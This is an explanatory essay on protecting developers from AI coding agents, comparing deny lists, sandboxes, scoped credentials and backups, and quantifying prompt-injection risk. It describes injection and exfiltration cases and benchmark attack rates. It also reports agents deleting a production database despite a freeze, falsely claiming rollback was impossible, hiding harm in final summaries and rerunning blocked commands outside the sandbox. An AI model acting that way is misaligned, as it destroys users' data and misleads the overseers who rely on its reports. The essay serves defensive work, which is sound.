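Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all let sandboxed commands read most of the disk by default. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* cites the usual folders for SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials as examples of what stays readable. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block, so the user has to name each one. Commands also inherit environment variables, the settings passed to a new process, along with any access tokens stored in them.

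A secret that a command can read is safe only while nothing can send it out. The command's output goes back to the model, so any secret the command prints reaches the model's provider, with or without a sandbox. A tool outside the sandbox could then send the secret from the model's context to somewhere else.

A stronger approach keeps the real secret out of the sandbox. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of an access token, and the proxy inserts the real token only in requests to sites the user has chosen. This requires the proxy to decrypt those requests, which it does not do by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for its cloud sessions. Git inside the session holds a limited credential, and an outside service checks each request, including the branch it would change, before attaching the real credential. Codex's cloud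 version makes secrets available while it installs the project's dependencies and removes them before the agent starts work.

### The project itself

Nearly every sandbox leaves the project writable, because an agent that could not change it would be of little use. A mistaken or malicious command can therefore still delete uncommitted work or break the code. Version control limits the loss if the developer has committed recently, so OpenAI advises frequent commits. Claude Cowork offers a setting that lets the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them.

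The project folder is also a route out of the sandbox, because trusted programs on the host may later act on files that a sandboxed command wrote there. Protected paths cover the best-known cases, such as hooks and editor settings, but not ordinary source code, which the developer may later run in an unrestricted terminal. A virtual machine has the same weakness if it shares the project folder with the host. Docker advertises its virtual machines for agents as having "no path back to the host". That may fairly describe the hardware boundary, but it does not cover files that the developer later opens or runs. Anthropic recommends reviewing the writable folders after an unattended session.

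### Permitted destinations

Anthropic's proxy checks the name of a site against a list and by default does not inspect encrypted traffic. It cannot tell a download from an upload. Code in the sandbox may also be able to reach an unlisted site, because the proxy relies on the name the program supplies.

A sandbox can let data out through an approved address, as Anthropic learned when an outside party disclosed a flaw in Claude Cowork. The product has to contact Anthropic's own service to work, so that address was on the allow list. A file in the user's folder contained planted instructions, and Claude followed them, sending other files from the folder to an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled. The proxy allowed the transfer because the destination was approved, so the data got out even though the sandbox, in Anthropic's words, "worked perfectly".

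Anthropic concluded that an entry on a network allow list is better understood as granting a capability than as filtering destinations. Approving a domain permits everything a program can do there, with any account. Checking only the domain leaves a gap like the one Chen and Lin found in deny lists, because it examines the form of a request, which is a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic fixed this by also checking whose session each request belonged to.

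The same reasoning applies to any site where strangers can hold accounts. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com, which is on Cursor's default allowlist, can let stolen data out. Codex avoids the problem by starting with the network off, but if a user turns access on without also enabling the feature that restricts destinations, commands can reach the whole internet.

### Tools and commands outside the boundary

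Claude Code's per-command sandbox does not cover its built-in file tools, web tools, hooks or local MCP tools. Hooks and local MCP tools run with the user's full access, and blocking a site for shell commands does not block it for the tool that fetches web pages. The sandbox has even less control over remote services. Scott Logic notes that a useful agent needs access to source control and issue trackers, often with permission to make changes, and may end up with most of the privileges the developer had on the local machine.

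Shell commands can leave the sandbox too. When one fails because of the sandbox, the model may try to rerun it outside. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user sees a prompt for this unless an allow rule already matches the command. A rule saved to avoid interruptions can therefore let that command run unsandboxed without a prompt. The per-command sandbox is weakest in the mode that skips permission prompts, when nobody is checking the agent's actions. In that mode, the retry needs no approval, and the proxy also admits sites that are not on the allow list unless the user has locked the list. Separate settings turn off the retry and lock the list.

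A sandbox also has to be in place before any untrusted code runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust its folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by waiting for the user's consent before reading the project's configuration.

Isolation has also failed on a larger scale. According to the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026.

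### What security staff can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor the agent's actions. The virtual machine that confined the agent also blocked this monitoring, so the software detected a single process but none of the commands run inside it.

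Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. The logs can help explain an incident but may come too late for anyone to stop it. Even a complete log may show nothing suspicious if the agent sent data through an approved connection.

How much monitoring a company loses depends on where the boundary lies. Commands in a per-command sandbox remain processes on the host, where monitoring software should still be able to observe them. A virtual machine hides them from that software, and a cloud session moves them off the company's computers. Codex can export records of approvals and tool results to a company's own logging system, but this is off by default. A company that moves its agents into virtual machines therefore has to replace the monitoring it loses.

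## Which of the two prevents accidents when nobody is attacking?

Most of the documented harm from AI agents so far has happened without an attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers publicly reported incidents from January 2025 to October 2026, and coding agents were the largest group. Of the 199 incidents that met its criteria, 72 caused harm in real use rather than in a test or demonstration. No attacker was involved in 62 of those 72, and only two were prompt injection. The most common harm was data loss. Attacks are probably under-reported, because a stolen password is easier to overlook than a deleted database.

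Nobody appears to have published a reliable rate of accidents per session. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, but neither count comes with the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. Wang and colleagues did measure a rate of a different kind. They rebuilt reported incidents offline, with the original hazard in place, and agents built on five current models repeated the harm in 18% to 33% of runs. Without the hazard, the figure was at most 1%. An accident rate would also need the share of ordinary sessions that contain such a hazard:

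P(accident) ≈ P(hazard) × P(harm | hazard).

The study estimates only the chance that a hazard leads to harm, and only for hazards that had already led to a reported incident. If one session in 1,000 (an invented figure) contained such a hazard, a 25% chance of harm would mean one accident in 4,000 sessions.

### Six accidents

Three of the accidents in Anthropic's internal log happened outside the developer's machine. In the branch clean-up described earlier, the agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and deleted them. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. A third attempted migrations on a production database, which is one that a live service depends on. A migration is a script that changes a database's structure, for example by removing a column. Anthropic attributes all three accidents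 to an overeager model, but it does not say what the engineers had asked for in the last two cases or whether any migration took effect.

The best-known accident happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where users build and host apps by instructing an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been building an app there for nine days. He had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing, and by SaaStr's account he had repeated this eleven times in capital letters. The agent then deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the agent said it had panicked when its queries came back empty, but a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence. The app's development and live versions shared a database, which Lemkin had not expected.

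The other two accidents destroyed files on the user's own computer. In 2026 a user of Claude Cowork reported that it had destroyed documents while reorganising an iCloud folder. To save space, a Mac can keep an empty placeholder for a document whose contents are in iCloud. The agent copied the placeholders to a new location and deleted the originals. Wang and colleagues rebuilt this case and ran it in Codex and Claude Code with approval prompts turned off. Both products lost the files in all three of their runs, and neither lost any in the version without the hazard. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not make the mistake when tested in the researchers' own harness.

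The last case comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files. An agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell expands an unquoted tilde to the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

### What each protection would have done

| Accident | Deny rule | Sandbox | Narrower credentials | Repair |
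|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared branches deleted | Probably prevents it | No help if Git can reach the server | Prevent it | Any copy that still has the commits |
| Access token uploaded | Helps only if it covers the file that held the token | Helps only if the cluster is not an approved address | Limit what the token can do | Cancel the token |
| Production migrations attempted | Unreliable | Often prevents it | Prevent it | Database backup |
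| Replit database deleted | Helps only against a direct command | No help, because the app needed the database | Prevent it | Lemkin recovered the data |
| iCloud documents deleted | Probably prevents it | No help, because the task needed the folder | No effect | Backup with the full contents |
| Home directory deleted | Probably prevents it | Prevents it | No effect | Backup |

These verdicts are inferences from how each protection works, except in the Replit case, where there is some experimental evidence. They also assume that the agent used the usual command and did not look for another after a refusal.

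The loss of the home directory is the only accident the sandbox clearly prevents, because the damage was local and outside the project. Such damage is common, though. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 42% involved harm outside the project: 15% to system files, 14% to the user's other files and 13% to secrets. Sandboxes usually restrict writes much more than reads by default, so a sandbox would address the first two groups, about 29% of the cases, but do less to protect secrets. This estimate is rough because the study includes attacks and covers only files.

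A sandbox that permits connections to a remote service does not stop an agent with valid credentials from deleting things there. A deny rule on the usual command would probably have protected the shared branches. A credential that can change only the agent's own branch, like the one in Anthropic's cloud sessions, is more reliable because it works however the agent writes the command.

The production migrations are harder to stop with a deny rule. Developers regularly run migrations on test databases, and the command often looks the same for test and production because the database's address comes from a settings file. A broad rule therefore blocks routine work, and a narrow one may miss the production run. Claude Code's sandbox would probably have blocked the connection, though partly by luck, since most database drivers cannot use its proxy. A developer who needed the test database would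 soon let the migration command run outside the sandbox, where it could reach production again.

Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit accident has the same difficulty. In it, the project's test setup recreates a table in the shared database, so an agent that runs the tests to check a fix also wipes the live records. A deny rule against deleting tables does not match `make test`. Models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database, and in none of the 15 runs where the tests used a temporary one. When the researchers ran it in Codex and Claude Code, both asked for permission because of the freeze, so the outcome also depends on the harness and the model.

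SaaStr likewise concluded that separate databases would have prevented the loss, and Replit introduced them within days. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. But when a user publishes an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the production database. If the agent deleted a column during development, publishing can delete it from production too, so the user should check for such changes first.

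### A short deny list

A deny list meant for accidents can be short. In the earlier invented example, three rules caught 95% of first attempts. An entry is worth adding if the sandbox would permit the action and the user could not easily undo it. It also helps if the agent seldom needs the action, because the rule will then rarely block useful work. Anthropic groups the block rules for auto mode partly by effect, and four effects cover most of the accidents above.

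| Effect | What the rules cover | Deny or ask |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible deletion | Recursive deletion of folders, Git commands that discard uncommitted work, deletion of cloud storage | Ask; deny in unattended sessions |
| Rewriting shared history | Forced pushes, deletion of remote branches | Deny |
| Production changes | Deployments, commands that remove infrastructure, known production database commands | Ask; deny in unattended sessions |
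| Reading secrets | SSH keys, cloud credentials, `.env` files | Deny |

The deny list should cover deletion because the sandbox has to leave the project writable. But banning deletion outright would be a nuisance, since agents have good reasons to delete folders such as old build output. Zhong and colleagues cite a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. With an ask rule, the user could have approved deleting the duplicates and kept the protection for everything else.

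A forced push replaces the history on the server with the agent's version, which can remove colleagues' commits. Agents rarely need one for routine work, so the rule seldom interferes with that work. Anthropic's auto mode allows ordinary pushes to the agent's own branch by default.

For production systems, the best candidates for a rule are commands with a distinctive name and few everyday uses. Claude Code once removed DataTalks.Club's production systems by running the "destroy" command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. A rule for that command is easy to write. Database commands are harder to sort by their wording. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who ran agents without approval prompts on machines whose credentials could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables there, but only temporary ones that the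 developers had just created and meant to rebuild. A deny rule would have blocked these two legitimate actions, but without any rule, nothing in the set-up would have stopped the same command from deleting a table that mattered. An ask rule lets the developer decide, though the prompt helps only if the developer reads the table's name.

Secrets belong on the deny list because the sandbox usually leaves them readable and nobody can undo a disclosure. The rules for secrets name file paths, and when Claude Code's sandbox is on, the operating system enforces them for scripts too, so they are the most dependable entries on the list. They also make other accidents less likely. With these rules, the agent in Anthropic's log that searched for other credentials after a login error would have found fewer. Path rules do not cover tokens in environment variables, so the developer should also keep production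 credentials out of the session's settings.

Some experimental evidence supports checks of this kind. Wang and colleagues tested protections including deny lists, allow lists, narrower credentials and spending caps. With one of these in place, agents caused harm in 2% to 5% of runs, depending on the model. The published totals combine all the protections and cover only some of the rebuilt incidents, so they do not show how much the deny lists contributed.

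### Restoring what the agent was allowed to change

Version control can undo most of what an agent does to the project's files. Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent edit files in the project without classifier review because the user can review the changes in version control.

But Git cannot restore uncommitted work, files outside the repository, or files that the project tells it to ignore, which often include large files and the `.env` file. VirtusLab, a software company, warns that nobody will review or roll back an agent's changes to files that version control does not track. An agent can also delete the Git history if the sandbox leaves the `.git` folder writable. Pushing the commits to a server creates a second copy, which is safer if the agent's credentials cannot rewrite it.

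Recovery often fails in practice. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved permanent loss, total or partial. People may be more likely to report the worst losses, so permanent loss could be less common among all accidents.

Files and databases outside version control need a backup that the agent cannot change. A mistaken command can destroy both the original and a backup on a connected, writable drive. The backup must also contain the actual data. In the iCloud case, a backup of only the placeholders would have been as empty as the agent's copies. For a production database, the agent's credentials should not be able to delete backups, and someone should test a restore before it is needed.

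After an accident, the user should check the files or database directly rather than rely on the agent's report. Replit's agent wrote that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin at first believed it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

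Another approach is to let the agent work on a copy of the project. VirtusLab lists one container tool that does this and returns the agent's changes as a patch, which the developer can inspect before applying. YoloFS, a Linux file system built by Zhong and colleagues, holds back all of an agent's file changes until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes remained pending, so the user could still reject them. Holding back file changes does not help with remote services, where a deleted branch or database table is gone as soon as the server carries out the command.

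## How does outside content change the threat?

An agent can delete the wrong folder by mistake, but prompt injection requires an attacker who gets instructions into text the agent reads. The risk of injection depends on how much outside content the agent reads, who could have written it, and whether anyone can inspect it before the agent does.

### Volume and the chance of a hijack

Call each web page, bug report, documentation file or tool reply that the agent reads an item. Let *q* be the share of items that contain hostile instructions, *s* the chance that the agent obeys a hostile item, and *n* the number of items it reads. A single item hijacks the agent with probability *qs* and fails to with probability 1 − *qs*. If the items are independent of one another, the chance of at least one hijack is

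1 − (1 − *qs*)ⁿ.

Suppose that one item in 10,000 is hostile and the agent obeys 1% of the hostile items it reads, so *qs* is one in a million. (Both rates are invented.) If a developer runs 250 sessions a year with 5 items in each, the agent reads 1,250 items, and the chance of at least one hijack in the year is about 0.1%. With 2,000 items in each session, the agent reads 500,000 items and the chance rises to about 39%, although the model and the attackers are the same.

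When the chance is small, it is approximately *nqs*, so halving *n*, *q* or *s* roughly halves it. The developer has little influence over *q*, but can lower *s* by choosing a more resistant model or adding a filter, and can lower *n* by giving the agent tasks that need less outside reading.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) roughly measured *q* for the public web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of one edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found planted instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one in 124,000. In their 5,200 trials on 13 models, the models followed such instructions 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure, and up to 8% of the time when they received plain text.

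| Share of hostile items | Success rate | Yearly risk at 1,250 items | Yearly risk at 500,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1.2% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 1 in 124,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 4% |

The measured share could overstate or understate the risk to a coding agent. Many of the planted instructions were not attempts to harm anyone. Of the 15,387 that the researchers confirmed across all their sources, about 4,000 tried to protect a site's data and about 3,000 tried to identify bots. But the search looked for 3,963 known phrases, so it missed instructions worded differently. A public project's bug tracker may also attract more or fewer attackers than the web pages the search covered.

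According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google scanned the same archive repeatedly and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that rate, the number would triple in a year. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

The formula's weakest assumption is that pages are independent. The planted instructions in Common Crawl came from 285 sites, with an average of 42 on each. An agent tends to read many pages from a few sites, so most agents would read no planted instructions and a few would read dozens. For the same average share of pages with planted instructions, this clustering makes at least one hijack less likely than the formula predicts, but it concentrates the risk on developers who work with an affected site.

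### When one file is enough

The formula fits an agent that comes across untargeted hostile text by chance. An attacker targeting a particular project can put the text where that project's agent is sure to read it, such as in a new bug report. For that item *q* is 1, and the agent needs to read only that one item, so *n* can be 1 as well. The chance of a hijack is then *s*, whether the agent reads five items a day or thousands.

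The attacker can also choose a text that makes *s* large. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file that Forever Security found on a customer's computer. The file resembled engineering guidelines and was aimed at Codex. In the company's tests, Codex followed the file's instructions and ran the attacker's software, or a harmless stand-in for it, in more than 90% of attempts. The researchers then wrote a different file for Claude Code, and that file worked about half the time.

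These rates are so high partly because a coding agent treats an instruction file as guidance to follow. Forever Security tested files designed to work, and it sells protection against them, so the rates are not estimates for hostile text in general. But a targeted attacker would also test a file before using it, so the formula's average over ordinary hostile items helps little in predicting what such an attacker can do.

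An attacker with no particular target can benefit from an attack that rarely works. As Anthropic points out in its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, one text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying the text, the attacker can expect about 20 hijacks and is almost certain to get at least one, even though the risk to each developer is small.

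### How often do injections succeed?

Gray Swan, a security company, runs tests in which attackers try to hijack models. On its Agent Red Teaming benchmark, Anthropic reports, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures, the figure was 5–6%. If the attempts had been independent, with a success rate of 0.1% each, 100 of them would have succeeded at least once with probability

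1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Anthropic rounded the 0.1%, which could explain this gap. A true rate of 0.06% would give 5.8% after 100 independent attempts, which matches the result. The gap is clearer for an older model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

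One reason is that an average can combine easy targets with nearly impossible ones. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one of ten test scenarios and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 1%, which would imply a 63% chance of success after 100 independent attempts. But 100 attempts in each scenario would almost certainly break the weak one and none of the others, so the average chance of success is about 10%.

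Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes a study in which automated attack tools tended to find one trick that worked and then reword it for task after task. One tool collected 7,132 working attacks and another 4,282, yet in three of four comparisons a model retrained on the larger collection was easier to hijack with new attacks than one retrained on the smaller. A model that resists a trick once will probably resist its rewordings too, so a model reported to have withstood thousands of attacks may have faced only a handful of distinct ones.

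Anthropic has stopped reporting results on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The replacement has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, including coding. Gray Swan built it with Anthropic, other developers, and British and American government institutes. The table compares the published results with those we would expect if each attempt were independent.

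| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect Prompt Injection | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

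The figures for Opus 4.7 come from a different benchmark, so they do not show that it resists attacks better than Opus 5. The newer benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Anthropic warns that such sets can give a false sense of security. It therefore ran a second test with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack coding agents. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Real attackers usually have a harder job, because they do not know the target's set-up and repeated attempts may give them away.

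The kind of task can matter more than the choice of model. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in the coding test and 29.7% in a browser-use test, both without added safeguards. With auto mode on, none of the browser attacks succeeded. The coding figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a coding agent that has a browser. In legal-work scenarios, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found success rates of 9.5% to 12.5% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 58% to 59% against GPT-5.4, depending on the harness.

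Comparisons between companies' models also need care. In the benchmark of 1,130 attacks, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some, and that would favour the competitors. Shade has a similar bias because its developers trained it against Claude models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions this when it warns against comparing different models' Shade results. Still, Anthropic's models did markedly better than OpenAI's in both the Gray Swan benchmark and the legal scenarios, so the difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

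### What an inspection can miss

A person who reads outside content before the agent acts on it may notice a planted instruction. But nobody will read 2,000 items in a session, and even with one web page, the person and the agent may see different text. About 70% of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata. Many of the others were in the visible part but styled so that a reader would not notice them. A reviewer therefore has to examine the text that the harness will pass to the model, not just the page in a browser.

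Software can search far more text than a person can, but it has trouble telling an attack from a discussion of attacks. Google describes an "overwhelming number of false positive detections" in its scan, many of them in research papers and educational posts. Khodayari and colleagues had the same problem with a phrase search of Common Crawl, confirming only 12,075 of its 27,860 matches after checking by hand. A coding agent that works on security software would regularly encounter such harmless examples.

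A second model can judge the text in context. Anthropic calls its version a probe, which examines each tool result before the main model acts on it. With probes on, Shade's success rate against Opus 5 fell from 0.56% of attempts to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios it broke fell from 13 to four. The probes made little difference for Mythos 5, where the success rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41% but the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11. A filter can also remove information that the agent needs. Help Net Security reports that in the study of repeated attacks, an agent behind a filter called PromptGuard completed only 16% of its real tasks under one attack, because the filter discarded every document it flagged.

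A defender has to inspect outside content before the agent acts on it, because the logs may not look suspicious afterwards. Anthropic gives this reason for checking tool results as they arrive, even though the checks slow the agent down.

An item can also change after someone has inspected it. The owner of a web page can edit it between the developer's visit and the agent's. A developer can read the code of a locally installed tool and keep that version, but the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after the developer approves it. Ox Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 67% of MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside tools and data, ran on computers that their publishers controlled, so nobody else could verify what code was running. Watching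 for suspicious changes would not have helped much, because 82% (presumably of the servers that Ox had flagged) were malicious in the first version Ox saw.

Files on the developer's side can change too. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from NVIDIA's red team, describes a test in which a malicious dependency rewrote a project's instruction file while Codex was building the project. Codex then followed the new instructions, made an unwanted change to the program and left the change out of its summary. A developer who read the instruction file before the build would not have seen the new instructions.

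OpenAI replied that this added little risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, which can already run code. That is a fair point about access, but the dependency also made the agent put a harmful change in the project's own code and describe the work misleadingly, and a reviewer may trust that description. Codex had no internet access during the test, so egress control would not have prevented the change. NVIDIA recommends that teams pin dependencies to exact versions and monitor instruction files for unexpected edits.

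Instructions planted in outside content can outlast the session. Anthropic warns that harnesses keep more and more text from one session to the next, in instruction files, saved memories and the state of scheduled agents. If planted instructions get into any of these, the agent reads them again each time it starts. Checking today's web pages and bug reports would not find them, because they may have arrived weeks earlier.

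Finally, outside content can bring in more content when it runs. In June 2026, researchers at Mozilla demonstrated an attack in which the downloaded project contained no malicious code. According to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*, the project's set-up instructions looked normal, and the harmful part arrived from elsewhere only after the agent had begun to follow them. A person or a malware scanner could have checked every file without finding it.

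Mozilla's researchers recommend that agents show the user what a command will actually execute, instead of judging the command by its text alone. This would help in simple cases but is hard to do in general, because what a program fetches can be determined while it is running. They also recommend treating the set-up instructions of an unfamiliar project as untrusted code, whatever the agent says about them. This second measure is more dependable. The attack shows that a clean repository can still be unsafe, but it was a demonstration, so it doesn't indicate how common such projects are.

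### Who can write to each source?

If nobody can inspect everything, the user has to rely partly on the people behind the content. Sources differ in how many people can write to them and whether those people can change the content after the user decides to trust it. The table lists the most trustworthy sources first.

| Source | Who can write to it | What weakens the trust |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own code | The user, and any program or agent with access to the folder | An earlier session may have added hostile text |
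| A colleague's branch | People with accounts on the project | Someone may have stolen an account, or the colleague may have copied text from elsewhere |
| Pinned dependencies | The package's maintainers, up to the chosen version | The chosen version may already be malicious |
| Remote tools | The operator, and whoever writes the data that the tool returns | The code and the data can both change without notice |
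| Public issues | Usually anyone with an account on the site | Strangers can add comments at any time |
| Web pages | The owner, and on many sites the visitors | The page can differ from one visit to the next |

A project pins a dependency by fixing it at an exact version. A pinned dependency may have more authors than a colleague's branch, but pinning stops them from changing the content later. This works only if the software checks that it received the version it requested. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw, disclosed in September 2026, in which Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not make this check for plugins, so a plugin could differ from the version someone had reviewed.

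The ranking is based on who can write the content, since a user can often find that out. It is a weaker guide to who wants to. For a targeted attack, public issues may belong at the bottom, because a stranger who files a bug report can be fairly sure that the project's agent will read it, but would have more trouble getting the agent to visit a particular web page.

When an agent combines several sources, the result is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy source. Suppose a helper agent reads ten web pages and writes a summary for the main agent. The summary comes from the user's own software, but strangers may have influenced every sentence in it. Anthropic sees this as a new route for prompt injection if the main agent trusts the helper's output more than it would have trusted the pages. Likewise, a forum answer pasted into a colleague's branch should get only as much trust as the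 forum.

### Untrusted text from a trusted connector

A user who approves a connector to an issue tracker is usually judging its maker and its code. Even if both are trustworthy, the connector can still deliver hostile text, as the GitHub connector described earlier did, because it fetches what other people have written.

A connector often signs in with the developer's account, so the agent can use the developer's permissions, while the person who wrote the bug report may have had permission only to post it. Khodayari and colleagues explain that many applications combine instructions and outside data in the same natural-language text, without a reliable way to keep them apart. If the model mistakes the report for an instruction, the agent carries out the outsider's request with the developer's permissions.

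Company platforms are vulnerable, not just public ones. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that hidden text in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft platform for managing code and tasks, could steer coding agents into reading sensitive data with a developer's permissions. Users may be less careful on such a platform because they log in to it through work. The risk depends on who else can add text to it, which may include contractors, customers or an automated feed from a public form.

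Anthropic suggests testing an unvetted remote connector with fake data in an isolated environment. The test can reveal a tool that misbehaves from the start, but not changes the operator makes later or content that strangers post afterward. The user therefore still needs to limit what the agent can do with the connector's replies.

### When the user pastes the attack

In February 2026 Anthropic ran a controlled exercise in which a researcher sent an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The request looked like ordinary collaboration, the prompt looked like routine work instructions, and the employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address 24 times.

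That 96% is far higher than the 0.1% that Anthropic reports for a single attempt against Opus 4.7. The two numbers come from different tests, and Anthropic does not name the model in the exercise, but the difference is too large for those details to explain all of it. Anthropic's defences against prompt injection check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants. In the exercise, the instructions came from the user, so there was no conflict to find. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

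A sample of 25 is small, but it is large enough to conclude that this prompt probably worked more than 80% of the time. The exercise doesn't show how often other prompts would work, or how often employees would run a prompt that someone sends them, a step the attacker cannot control. It does establish that a pasted prompt should be trusted only as much as the person who wrote it. A user who hasn't read the prompt closely is passing on outside content, and the agent cannot tell that it came from someone else.

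Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, namely egress control to block the transfer and file restrictions to keep the credentials out of reach. After the exercise, staff discussed the working prompt on Slack, their internal messaging system, until somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Nobody in the conversation meant any harm, but a channel that only colleagues could write to now contained a working attack. Staff then added a distinctive marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

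### Settings that come with the project

A downloaded project can include settings for the coding agent, and some of those settings can make the harness run programs. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a new folder, but the three flaws mentioned earlier let a project run code before the user answered. In the most direct case, Claude Code processed the project's settings during start-up, so a developer who downloaded a project only to review a proposed change could have run its author's code before the question appeared.

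Claude Code had treated a stranger's file like the user's own because it was on the user's disk. The model played no part in this failure, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented it. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent, and it advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its configuration as cautiously as they would a request from the internet.

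The fix depends heavily on the user's answer. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security that refusing trust makes a coding agent unusable on the project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". He thinks the prompt doesn't protect users. But according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both pointed to the trust prompt when they declined his company's reports of other weaknesses.

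Weizman gives no figure for how many people accept the prompt, and he overstates the case, because a harness that waits for an answer does help a user who looks through an unfamiliar project first. But the user must make a single decision about a whole folder, often before reading any of it. That decision may also still apply when the next update adds someone else's files.

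## What does each choice cost in everyday work?

Deny lists and sandboxes both cause friction through prompts, blocked legitimate work, set-up and upkeep, but they do so in different places.

| Cost | Deny list | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | None from deny rules, but one each time an ask rule matches | Few for commands that stay inside, but one for each new site or exit |
| Legitimate work blocked | Harmless uses of a listed command | Commands that need files, sites or programs outside |
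| Set-up | A few lines in a settings file | Anything from one setting to a custom container |
| Upkeep | New patterns as tools and habits change | New folders, sites and credentials as the project changes |

A short deny list takes a few minutes to write, but it saves the user almost no prompts, because most unlisted commands still need approval in Manual mode. A handful of rules against accidents will rarely need changing, but a list meant to block every way of deleting a file would need dozens more commands, by Chen and Lin's count, and still more whenever someone installs a new tool.

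A sandbox takes more work at the start but removes many permission prompts. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced these prompts by 84% in internal use, which would take a developer from 50 a day to eight. It did not say how it measured this, over what period or for how many people, and its staff presumably know the product better than most customers. The figure also predates auto mode. Developers whose sessions start in that mode already see few prompts, so a sandbox removes fewer for them.

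*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a snapshot of Codex use at OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed to leave it. At that rate, a user who had to approve each exit manually would be interrupted about 14 times in a session of 200 actions. The proportion will vary with the project and the sandbox's settings.

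### What an approval rate can show

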